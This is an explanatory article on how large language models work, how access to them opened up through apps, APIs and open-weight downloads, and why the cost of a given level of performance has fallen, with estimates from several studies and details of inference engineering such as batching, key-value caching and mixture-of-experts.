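# Why large language models became cheap and widely available, and what changes when people run them on their own machines

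## What a language model is and how access to it opened up

A large language model, or model for short, is a program that continues text. Developers train it on very large amounts of writing until it can continue from almost any beginning. It can answer questions and write software because an answer or working code is a good continuation of the request. ChatGPT, the chat service of the American company OpenAI, brought such models to the general public in 2022. By the end of 2026, anyone with a web browser can use a capable model for free, and anyone with a large enough disk can download a model that its developer has put online.

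### Tokens, weights, training and inference

A model handles text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. A short common word is usually one token, while a long or rare word is split into several. The model takes in all the tokens so far and computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software around the model picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This basic procedure takes about 800 rounds to produce a 600-word answer, which is why most providers who sell access to other companies charge by the token.

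The model calculates the probabilities through a very long series of multiplications and additions that combine the incoming text with a fixed set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Everything the model has learned from its training text is stored in the weights, and it has no separate store of facts. A model's size is usually measured by its number of weights. Amazon's Ergo model, published in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them at a time, according to *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026). Running a model also requires its architecture (the plan of which numbers multiply which) and some code, but these are small and often public. The weights are the expensive part, but they are ordinary files, so anyone who has a copy can run the model.

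Training sets the weights, which start out as random numbers. The developer's software feeds in a stretch of text, looks at the probability the model gave to each token that came next, and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability. The penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave the right token a probability of 90%, and 4.6 if it gave it 1%. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Further rounds of training turn the model from one that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions, or make it better at some kind of work. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months, and the developer has to pay for this before it has any customers for the model.

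Inference means running the finished model. The weights no longer change, and each answer requires only the arithmetic for its own tokens. Amazon charges $1 per million tokens that Ergo reads and $3 per million that it writes, so a 300-word question with a 600-word answer costs less than a third of a cent. Longer jobs cost more because they use more tokens. Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task on the company's in-house set of software engineering tasks.

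Developers pay to train each model once, but they keep making new models, though not always from scratch. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro by further training an earlier model, Kimi K3, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. A developer can spread one training bill over billions of answers, and a person who downloads published weights pays only for the machine and electricity to run them.

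### Five ways to reach a model

A closed model is available only through its developer or the developer's partners. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, though many people use such models through an ordinary website without downloading anything.

| Way of access | Who holds the weights | Who sees the text | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free app | The developer | The developer | The developer |
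| Subscription | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| API | The developer or a partner cloud company | The company that runs the model, and the maker of any software in between | The company that runs the model, and the maker of any software in between |
| Open-weight model on a third party's servers | The host, and anyone else with a copy | The host, unless special hardware shuts it out | The host, though the user can move to another |
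| Open-weight model on one's own machine | The user | Nobody else, while the software stays offline | Nobody from a distance |

A free app and a subscription differ in usage limits and often in which model the customer gets. In both cases the text travels to the company's servers and the answer travels back, and the company can close an account or retire a model when it likes. (The developer of an open-weight model can run an app too. The table's first two rows then still describe what happens to the text, but the developer is no longer the only holder of the weights.)

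An API (application programming interface) is a paid connection through which other software sends requests to a model on someone else's servers. A homework app or a company's customer-service window may work this way without naming the model to its users. Both the model's developer and the app maker can then control users' access. When OpenAI (2020) launched its first API, it reviewed every app before it could go live and said it would end access for uses such as harassment and spam. If a developer ends an app maker's access, all of the app's users lose access to the model through that app.

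A company can host an open-weight model that it had no part in training. Lee (2026), in *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models*, describes one such host, Maple AI, which has a free plan and a $20-a-month plan and lets customers choose among several open-weight models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. Lee, an outspoken critic of OpenAI and Anthropic, recommends Maple for privacy because it runs the models inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that are meant to keep even the server's operator from reading what passes through. Customers still have to trust the chip's maker and the host's set-up. An ordinary host has no such seal and can read everything. With either kind of host, customers can switch to a competitor if it offers the same model.

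When people run a model on their own machine, their text can stay there, but it leaves once they let the model search the web. The developer can still attach conditions. Gillin reports that Ergo's licence lets people run, fine-tune (train further on a small set of examples), modify and redistribute the model for free, subject to an acceptable-use policy. Amazon could sue a violator, but it cannot switch off the model on a computer it does not operate.

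Some open-weight models are too large for a personal computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, it takes up 2.8 terabytes, nearly ninety times the memory of a 32-gigabyte gaming card. Companies and universities can run such a model on their own servers, but people run much smaller open-weight models on laptops.

### Why open-weight is not the same as open-source

The term "open source" overstates how open most downloadable models are, although people often use it for any of them. In ordinary software, it means that anyone may read, change and share the source code, the instructions that programmers wrote. A file of weights is different because nobody wrote it and nobody can tell from reading it how it was produced.

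The Open Source Initiative (2024), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, released a definition of open source AI on 28 October 2024, after a year of public consultation. Under this definition, people must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. So that people can exercise these freedoms, the developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system".

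The part about data drew the most discussion. A developer must share the training data that it legally can, but a thorough description is enough for the rest. Critics want all of the data released, arguing that nobody can fully reproduce or check a system without it. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* replies that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and shut out fields like medicine, where privacy law keeps hospitals from sharing records. The critics are right that an outsider can't rerun the training exactly from a description. But the dispute has little bearing on the best-known downloadable models, because they don't meet even the looser standard.

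Volunteers tested existing models against the definition while it was being drafted. Among those that passed were Pythia and OLMo, from the non-profit research groups EleutherAI and AI2, and Google's older T5. BLOOM and Falcon would probably have passed with different licences. Meta's Llama 2, Elon Musk's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible terms, or both. The organisation does not treat these results as certification or rule on individual models, but the definition's text makes some cases easy to decide. For example, Ergo's acceptable-use policy conflicts with the freedom to use the system for any purpose, so Amazon calls the model "open-weights".

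Someone who downloads only a model's weights can run the model, fine-tune it and pass it on as far as the licence allows, but cannot find out what text it was trained on or retrain it from scratch without some of that text.

### From GPT-2 to Amazon Ergo

More people can use a good language model now than in 2019, and more can have a copy of its weights, but these two kinds of access did not always grow together.

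OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019 because it worried about disinformation. It released a version with 124 million weights in February, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. By then, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 on their own. OpenAI released the full version, with 1.5 billion weights, on 5 November and described the staged release as a test case for later developers.

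OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, had 175 billion weights (Fortune, 2020), more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In June 2020 OpenAI kept those weights private and offered applicants access through an API. It gave three reasons: the income would pay for research, few outsiders could afford to run so large a model, and a company can withdraw an API from people who misuse it but cannot withdraw a published file.

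OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and made it free to use during what it called a research preview. The company still kept the model's weights to itself, but users no longer needed to know any programming. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that 100 million people a month were using the service by January 2023.

The weights of a modern model leaked soon afterwards. In February 2023 Meta, Facebook's parent company, offered its LLaMA model to researchers it approved case by case. In early March somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread over file-sharing networks within days, as CyberScoop reported. Meta deliberately published later versions, including the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 in 2024.

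In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this approach a few months earlier with its closed model o1. The research group Epoch AI judged that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to a summary in its *Open-weight models*.

During 2026 open-weight models grew to sizes that people had expected only closed developers to attempt. DeepSeek's V4-Pro and LongCat-2.0, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, each had 1.6 trillion weights, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. Moonshot AI announced the still larger Kimi K3 in mid-July and then published its weights and a technical report. Moonshot first offered the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, through its own apps and API, then released it as a download on 4 November.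 The download came 64 days after a closed model first reached the same score, according to Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo. Its cloud division already hosted more than 100 open-weight models, but Ergo was the first the company had built from scratch. Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that customers can use Ergo through Bedrock, Amazon's paid service for running models, or download it from Hugging Face, a website where developers post weights. In its announcement, Amazon compared Ergo with seven other open-weight models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Mistral Large 4 from France.

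## How fast the price of a given level of performance has fallen

The cost of a good answer depends not only on the price per token, such as Amazon's $3 per million written tokens, but also on how many tokens the model writes and whether a cheaper model would have done just as well. Estimates of how fast AI has become cheaper range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, mostly because researchers have measured different things.

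### Token prices, fixed scores and the best model

The price per token is the figure on a provider's price list. The cost of a fixed score is the lowest bill for reaching a set level of performance with any model on the market. To find it, researchers choose a score, say 75%, on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions with known answers) and find the model that reaches it for the least money. The cost of the best model is the bill for running whichever model holds the record at the time, so the model being priced changes whenever the record is broken.

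One sum connects the three:

*cost of an answer = (tokens read × price per token read) + (tokens written × price per token written)*

Price lists show the price per token, but the cost of an answer also depends on how many tokens the model produces. If an older model charges $10 per million tokens and answers a question in 1,000 tokens, the answer costs one cent. If a newer model charges $2 per million but works through the problem in writing first and produces 20,000 tokens, the answer costs four cents, or four times as much, even though each token is five times cheaper.

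### Token prices since 2020

OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020, and Google charged $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) uses these two prices to calculate a 600-fold fall in token prices, which is just under fourfold a year. But this compares an expensive model with a cheap one, and prices did not fall evenly across the market. Du sorted 62 price records into tiers and fitted a curve of steady decline to each. Economy models halved in price every 1.1 years and mid-priced ones every 1.55 years. Flagship prices showed almost no trend, and the curve explained only 3% of their variation. This result is partly due to the sorting, because Du defined a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so any flagship whose price fell to $5 or less would have left the tier.

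Individual models rarely get much cheaper after their release. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that the price of the same model fell by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Over the same period, the average posted price of the benchmarked models on sale rose slightly. Buyers got better quality for their money because developers kept releasing stronger models at prices close to those of the models they surpassed.

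Zhu estimated one capability score per model from results on 64 benchmarks, then calculated how token prices changed among models of equal capability. Prices fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. They fell in steps, and half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and two small versions of GPT-5 entered the data. From January to July 2026, these prices did not fall.

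A 40% annual fall means that prices drop by a factor of about 1.7 each year. This average covers every listing, including many that a careful buyer would not choose, and counts a model with few users as heavily as a popular one. Zhu also had 2025 usage records for 56 models. Among these, prices at equal capability fell about 7-fold that year, or about 21-fold when weighting each model by the tokens people bought from it. The sample is too small to be strong evidence, but it suggests that customers moved towards models that offered more capability for the price.

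### Epoch AI's estimate of 13-fold a year

Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, about 8% of the original cost remains after a year (0.53⁴), a 13-fold fall. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that this is about six times the pace at which computing power became cheaper. Coarser evidence suggests a similar rate back to November 2021. The cost fell faster for mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than for games such as chess (7- to 10-fold).

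The average combines a fast initial decline with a much slower later one. When a model first reaches a given score, the cost of that score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a score can briefly charge a premium, until competitors and better technology bring the price down.

Their main example comes from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. In January 2025 it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75%. Just under 18 months later OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. (They name the earlier model as o3, but Epoch AI's own data date o3 to April 2025, so they probably mean the smaller o3-mini.)

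This is far more than the average rate would produce. At 13-fold a year, the price would fall about 47-fold in 18 months, so the fall in this example is some fifteen times larger. Part of the difference is due to timing, because models had only recently become able to score 75% on this exam, and prices fall fastest in that early phase. If the yearly rate declined smoothly from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years, the price would fall about 140-fold in the first 18 months. The remaining factor of five comes from the choice of example, which tracks one score on one benchmark and ends just after the release of a remarkably cheap model. The price cut is real, but a similar one for the same exam is unlikely in the next 18 months.

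The gap between 13-fold and Zhu's 1.7-fold is harder to explain. Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above a fixed capability level, and it fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year, depending on the level, so looking only at the cheapest models does not explain the gap. Two other differences probably matter more. First, Zhu set the levels at the median and upper quartile of the models on sale in January 2025, well below the record scores whose cost falls fastest. Second, Epoch AI measured the full cost of an answer, searching across models, reasoning settings and token budgets, so its figure includes savings from newer models that need fewer tokens to reach an old score. Zhu's main index measures price per token, which excludes those savings.

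### The MIT estimate and its split by cause

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), an MIT paper first circulated in November 2025 and revised in March 2026, estimates a slower fall in prices and tries to separate the causes. The researchers used archived web pages from Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks model prices, to find the lowest available token prices for each model between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used when Epoch AI ran it on a benchmark, to get the cost of running the whole test.

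They did this for GPQA Diamond, for a set of practice problems modelled on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and for SWE-bench Verified, where models fix problems in real software projects. The GPQA sample was the largest, with 138 prices for 93 models, while the SWE-bench sample had 21 prices for 19 models.

For each benchmark they then fitted this equation:

*log(bill) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time + error*

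The logit of a score is the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. It stretches the scale near the top, so going from 90% to 95% is a bigger step than going from 50% to 55%. The key number is *c*, the yearly change in the logarithm of the bill among models with the same score. If *c* is −1.67, for example, the bill falls by a factor of 5.3 each year.

Gundlach and colleagues' main sample excludes every model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a buyer who cared about cost would not pick it. The table gives the factor by which the cost of reaching a fixed score fell each year, with 90% confidence intervals. A factor below 1 would mean that the cost rose.

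| Benchmark | Best-value models | Best-value open-weight models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6-fold (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.8-fold (2.1 to 6.8) |
| Practice AIME | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7-fold (1.9 to 11.3) | 7.0-fold (3.7 to 13.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32.2) | Too few models | 1.6-fold (0.4 to 6.9) |

They put the overall fall in price at 5- to 10-fold a year. Like Epoch AI, they found that prices fell fastest for the newest levels of performance. On GPQA Diamond, the price for the highest-scoring group fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest-scoring group.

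Gundlach and colleagues argue that hosts offering the same open-weight model undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of running the chips. If so, shrinking profit margins explain little of the fall in open-weight prices, and the rest comes from technology. Some of that is cheaper hardware, since the same amount of computing became about 30% cheaper each year, a factor of 1.4. Dividing the open-weight rates of 4.6 and 4.7 by this factor leaves about 3.2 and 3.3, and they attribute this roughly threefold yearly gain to better algorithms.

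Competition is then measured as the gap between the open-weight rate and the faster overall rate. On GPQA Diamond, the published factors that multiply to give the overall rate are 3.2 for algorithms, 1.4 for hardware and 1.2 for competition. On the practice AIME, they are 3.3, 1.4 and 2.5. Algorithms are the largest factor on both benchmarks, while competition contributes little on GPQA Diamond and much more on the practice AIME. The confidence intervals are wide enough that these shares could shift considerably.

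"Algorithms" is also a loose label for what remains after the other two factors are removed. The remainder includes better training data, mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the weights for each token), distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and any error in the estimates of the other two factors. Du calculated a similar remainder and concluded that software and model design explain the entire fall in cost, with hardware contributing nothing. But Du's remainder may also include cuts in profit margins, and Du's price series has a break in May 2024, which Du attributes to a price war that DeepSeek helped to start. The MIT split is more believable because it at least includes an attempt to remove the effect of margins.

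### Why the 2025 estimates were so much higher

In a 2025 study of six benchmarks, Epoch AI reported that the price of a given level of performance was falling between 9- and 900-fold a year. GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12 per million tokens. The trend line through the models in between shows the price falling 40-fold a year.

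Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their result is lower than the 2025 study's. That study compared prices per token, so it did not account for the growing number of tokens that newer models, especially reasoning models, use per question. It also included the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and it had far fewer models per benchmark.

The highest estimate in the range shows the effect of having few models. In Epoch AI's data, the price trend for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond is based on four models released within seven months of 2024, the most expensive at $7.50 and the cheapest at $0.12. Extrapolated to a full year, that trend is a roughly 900-fold fall. But prices drop fastest just after a new level of performance appears, which is when the seven months began, and that pace does not last.

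Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the group's 2025 figures less than ideal evidence because they ignore reasoning models and are unusually easy for developers to distort by tuning their models to the tests. The group's newer 13-fold estimate counts the full cost and is much closer to the MIT result.

### The best model has become dearer to run

The top-scoring models became more expensive to run even as the price of reaching any fixed score fell. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the cost of running the top-scoring model on each benchmark grew between 3- and 18-fold a year. In their example, inference becomes 10 times cheaper but the next small improvement takes 100 times as much of it, so the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI,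 a set of reasoning puzzles.

The exact growth rate is uncertain because only five to seven models per benchmark held the record in the data. A comparison over more models supports the same conclusion for GPQA Diamond, where record scores rose 48% faster than scores at a constant cost, so a good part of the apparent progress came with higher spending. The difference was only 14% on the practice AIME and 12% on SWE-bench Verified.

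Newer results show the same pattern. *Razavi-Bench* (Zhang, Toomey and Jang, 2026) tested 73 models on 50 questions about analog circuits, asking each question three times. In November 2026, a score of about 88% cost under $3 for all 150 answers, and 95% cost about $8. Reaching the record of 98.3% cost another $20.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that this burden will last. His argument starts from how developers train reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and the training software strengthens whatever led to correct ones. A developer can improve results either by doing more of this training or by letting the finished model write more before it answers.

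Ord compared the gains from inference and reinforcement learning using charts OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much inference raised the model's score on the AIME from about 20% to about 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to about 66%, roughly half the gain. Matching the gain from inference would therefore take 100 × 100, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Developers could afford jumps of that size while this kind of training was a tiny part of their budgets, but Ord expects them to become impractical soon. Most further gains would then have to come from longer answers, which, unlike training, add to a company's costs every time somebody asks a question.

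In its reply, Epoch AI agrees that new abilities are often expensive to use at first but disputes that they stay expensive. Its example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini had to write about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of them. In December 2025, GPT-5.2, on a low setting, needed about 5 million. Token use fell nearly ninefold, but each of the newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. If prices fell 10-fold a year, the fastest decline Epoch AI considers, a task that cost $50,000 when a model first managed it would cost $500 two years later.

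Epoch AI also doubts the factor of 10,000. OpenAI's charts had few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axis. In separate experiments at much smaller scale, a better training method more than doubled the return on reinforcement learning. Neither side has much evidence on this point, because developers do not publish the data that would settle it.

The two positions on cost mostly describe different customers. A company that wants the same kind of invoice processed next year as this year will pay much less for it. But a company that must always have the strongest model, perhaps because its competitors do, may well pay more each year, as the MIT figures suggest. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* raises the same concern about models that carry out long tasks on their own. As Epoch AI points out, that analysis includes only models that were the best available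 on release, so it cannot show how cheap a given task became afterwards. Epoch AI also worries that prices may fall more slowly in future, because below some size a model may be too small to work well as an agent, however well its developer trains it.

### Benchmark scores and real work

All the estimates that show a fast fall in price rely on exam-like questions, and a cheap model that matches an expensive one on an exam may not match it at work. Epoch AI itself raises this problem. Distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and to be more brittle elsewhere, so benchmarks may exaggerate how far the price of a given level of performance has fallen.

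Estimates can also be wrong because benchmark questions or answers leak into training text. Newer models then score higher than their ability deserves, and the price of a given level of performance seems to fall faster than it does. Zhu checked for signs of leakage in the benchmarks that link older and newer models and found them in six of the nine that could be checked. Dropping those six barely changed the ranking of the models but reduced the estimated price fall. Under two of Zhu's three statistical treatments, the estimate dropped from 53–59% a year to 30–32%. Under the main treatment, it dropped from 40% to 29% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from no change in price.

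Razavi-Bench has a similar weakness. The cost of scoring 90% on it fell 17-fold in five months, from $79.33 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 to $4.77 with Hy4 in November. The full reference answers became public on 30 June. Zhang and colleagues point out that nearly 90% of the rise in the top score came before that date, so leaked answers cannot explain most of it. But almost all of the price fall came afterwards, so their argument doesn't rule out leaked answers as a cause of that fall.

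They also found that a correct answer had become only somewhat cheaper. On questions that models answered perfectly both before 2026 and since July 2026, the typical price of a perfect answer fell from 5.2 cents to 3.9 cents because cheaper models can now answer correctly. Within each question, a perfect answer became more expensive, since the length of answers grew faster than the price of tokens fell. However, they ran every model at its highest reasoning effort. Someone trying to save money would have turned the effort down on easy questions, and Epoch AI's method includes that saving.

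The price of a finished piece of work is even harder to measure. Zhu tried and could neither establish nor rule out a decline. The available token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and the data included only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's 13-fold figure. Mira, a reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's summary, argued that the full price of such work includes failed attempts, checking software and a person who signs off on the result, and that it must be falling much more slowly.

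A cheaper model saves little when human checking makes up most of a job's cost. If a job takes $1 of model time and $20 of human checking, a 13-fold fall in the price of the model cuts the total from $21 to $20.08. If the job needs no checking, or software can do it, the total falls nearly 13-fold, so the figure is a fair guide to savings only for jobs of this kind.

Some work has no price to track yet because no tested model can do it well enough. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test of six models on tasks from the group's own staff. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on its index of AI capability.

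### Whether investors are paying for the trend

Another commenter on the same summary, Nils Lehr, objected that AI companies sell at a loss with investors' money, so better technology only partly explains the falling prices. This is a fair point about the level of prices, but it explains less of the trend than it seems to. If a company always charges half of what an answer costs it, its prices fall exactly as fast as its costs. Prices fall faster than costs only if the subsidy covers a growing share of those costs. If a company went from charging its full costs to charging half of them within a year, a 6.5-fold fall in costs would appear as a 13-fold fall in prices. To produce the whole 13-fold yearly fall by subsidy, it would have to charge a thirteenth of its costs after one year and a 169th after two, which is hard to believe of an entire industry.

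A single price does not show how large the subsidy is. DeepSeek launched its reasoning model R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du infers that OpenAI's price mostly reflected market power, since nobody could profitably charge $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive, but this assumes DeepSeek was making a profit. List prices also leave out the discounts that large customers negotiate. Zhu notes that if those discounts grew, the prices actually paid fell faster than list prices, so the error can go in either direction.

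Open-weight models provide the best available check on whether subsidies and shrinking margins explain the fall in prices. A host that did not train the model has less reason to sell it at a loss for years, and Gundlach and colleagues removed listings with a price of zero, which they took to be promotions. Among these models, the cost of a fixed score still fell 4.6- to 4.7-fold a year. This is not proof, because some hosts may also lose money. But if their prices roughly reflect their costs, subsidies and shrinking margins together account for little of the fall on GPQA Diamond and for a factor of about 2.5 on the practice AIME.

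## Why each answer takes less computing than it used to

Better technology probably explains most of the fall in the prices hosts charge for open-weight models. In an analysis of 2025 prices, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues divide the technical savings between models that need fewer weights per token to reach the same quality and engineering that makes each weight cheaper to use. Following one request through a data centre is the easiest way to understand both.

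### From prompt to answer

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through a request with an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer. The request goes to Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot AI model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips.

In the first stage, called prefill, the chips process all 8,000 tokens of the prompt in parallel. In the second, called decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, so the chips have to run the model 1,000 times in a row.

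To process a token, a model does about two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight it uses. The weights it uses for a token are called active. In an ordinary model, called dense, every weight is active. The model also compares tokens with one another, a step called attention, which adds little work in a short text and a lot in a long one.

By this rule, reading a token takes as much arithmetic as writing one, but Amazon charges three times as much for tokens that Ergo writes. Writing costs more because the chips must move the weights from memory into their processors before they can multiply anything. During prefill, they do this once for the whole prompt, but during decode they must do it again for each token of the answer.

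### Serving many users with one reading of the weights

Hosts reduce this cost by batching, which means writing answers for many users at once. The chips fetch the weights, compute the next token for every user in the batch, and then fetch the weights again. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, takes the time for one such step on a single chip to be the longer of two times, because the chip can fetch and calculate simultaneously:

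*time to fetch = bytes per weight × number of weights ÷ memory speed*

*time to calculate = 2 × number of weights × number of users ÷ arithmetic speed*

Meta's Llama 3 8B, a dense model with 8 billion weights, takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Nvidia's H100 chip reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second and performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second. For each token, it needs 4.8 milliseconds to read the weights but only 0.016 milliseconds to do one user's arithmetic. Since one read of the weights can serve many users, the chip could write a token for each of 300 users in the time it takes to write one. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, as Erdil assumes, a million tokens cost about $2.65 with one user and less than a cent with 300.

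Hosts don't get that low in practice. Erdil cites a 2024 price of 20 cents per million tokens for this model, at about 400 tokens a second for each user. That is nearly twice as fast as the single chip in the example, and faster service costs more. Still, batching gives data centres a large advantage over home computers, where one person usually has nobody to share the weights with.

On Epoch AI's rack, fetching the weights for a 1,000-token answer takes 868 milliseconds in total, whether 100 or 800 people share the rack. Each user adds about 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic. The rack can do much of this arithmetic while it waits for memory, partly because it starts on the next users' prompts while it writes the current answers. By Epoch AI's formula, an increase from 100 users to 869 raises the rack's output from about 109,000 tokens a second to about 667,000. Beyond 869 users, arithmetic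 becomes the bottleneck, and adding users only slows everyone down. These figures assume the chips reach their rated speeds. After comparing its full model with 111 measured runs, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the rack's output by more than a third.

### Storing earlier work, and shrinking the store

For every token, each attention layer computes a key and a value, which are two lists of numbers. When the model processes a later token, it uses the key to determine how relevant the earlier token is and takes information from the value. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they never change as the text grows, and the server can store them in a key-value cache. Without a cache, the model would have to process the entire text again for every new token. In Epoch AI's example, that would mean processing about 8.5 million tokens instead of 9,000.

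But the cache takes up memory, and the chips must reread it for every new token. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares it to a private notebook for each conversation. Batching lets users share one reading of the weights, but each conversation's cache must still be read separately. Longer texts also require more arithmetic for attention. When the prompt grows from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens, Epoch AI's rack reaches its arithmetic limit at 130 users instead of 869.

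DeepSeek has worked on shrinking the cache over several generations of its models. A standard attention layer makes many comparisons in parallel and stores keys and values for each. DeepSeek's latent attention stores one short list of numbers per token, from which the layer could rebuild all the keys and values. Rebuilding them at every step would be slow, so engineers combine this step with neighbouring calculations in advance, and the model then works directly on the short list. Kimi K2.6 also uses this method. Epoch AI estimates that the method roughly quadruples the arithmetic for attention, but this is worthwhile during decode, when memory is the bottleneck.

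DeepSeek's next step was to merge the entries of several neighbouring tokens into one. In some layers, the model also looks only at the entries most relevant to the new token. At a length of one million tokens, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) puts the cache at about 2% of its size in a common older design. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company describes a later model in which several layers share one cache and most entries use only four bits per number. The main cache takes up 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than in DeepSeek's first model. A 100,000-token conversation therefore needs 89 megabytes instead of about 39 gigabytes. (There is also a small separate cache for the most recent tokens, which doesn't grow with the text.)

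A smaller cache also costs less to store on disk. When a program resends a long conversation with one new line at the end, the server can load the saved cache and process only that line.

### Using a fraction of the weights

A mixture-of-experts design reduces the arithmetic a model has to do. Developers split the largest part of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token, so that only those run. Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion, or less than 4%, are active for each token.

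*GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes how the router works. Each token reaches a layer as a list of 7,168 numbers. The router multiplies this list by a matrix of weights to get a score for each of the 896 experts, adds a correction to each score and selects the 16 highest. The layer adds up the chosen experts' outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Two further experts process every token. DeepSeek's models use similar corrections, which the training software adjusts to spread the work evenly. Otherwise, a few heavily used experts could become a bottleneck while others did almost nothing.

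This design saves arithmetic but not memory, because the next token may use any of the experts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, cites Mixtral, which has 47 billion weights and uses 13 billion per token. Mixtral matched the quality of the dense Llama 2 70B with less than a fifth of the arithmetic, but a host still had to hold all 47 billion weights in memory. Batching also becomes harder. One user uses only a few experts at a time, but hundreds of users together use nearly all of them, so the chips have to fetch most of the model at every step, which is worthwhile only for a host with many customers.

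Newer models perform competitively while using few of their weights for each token. K2-Horizon, an open model from 2026, uses 23 billion of its 375 billion. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the model was the best or second-best open-weight model on most coding and agent benchmarks at its release, although all but one of the models in the comparison used more weights per token. It did worse on expert-level science.

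The total number of weights still matters for factual knowledge. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion weights, less than a fifth as many as V4-Pro. DeepSeek found that Flash reasoned about as well as Pro when it could write more before answering, but that Flash had less factual knowledge.

### Training small models for longer

A developer can also reduce the computing each answer takes by making the model smaller and training it on more text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a model called Chinchilla to test how best to divide a fixed training budget between model size and amount of text. They recommended about 20 tokens of text per weight. BLOOM, an open-weight dense model released that year and about the size of GPT-3, was trained on only about two tokens per weight.

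The DeepMind rule minimises the computing needed for training, but a popular model may take more computing to run than to train. In August 2025 Epoch AI reported that the amount of training text per active weight in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models used about 20 times as much as DeepMind recommended.

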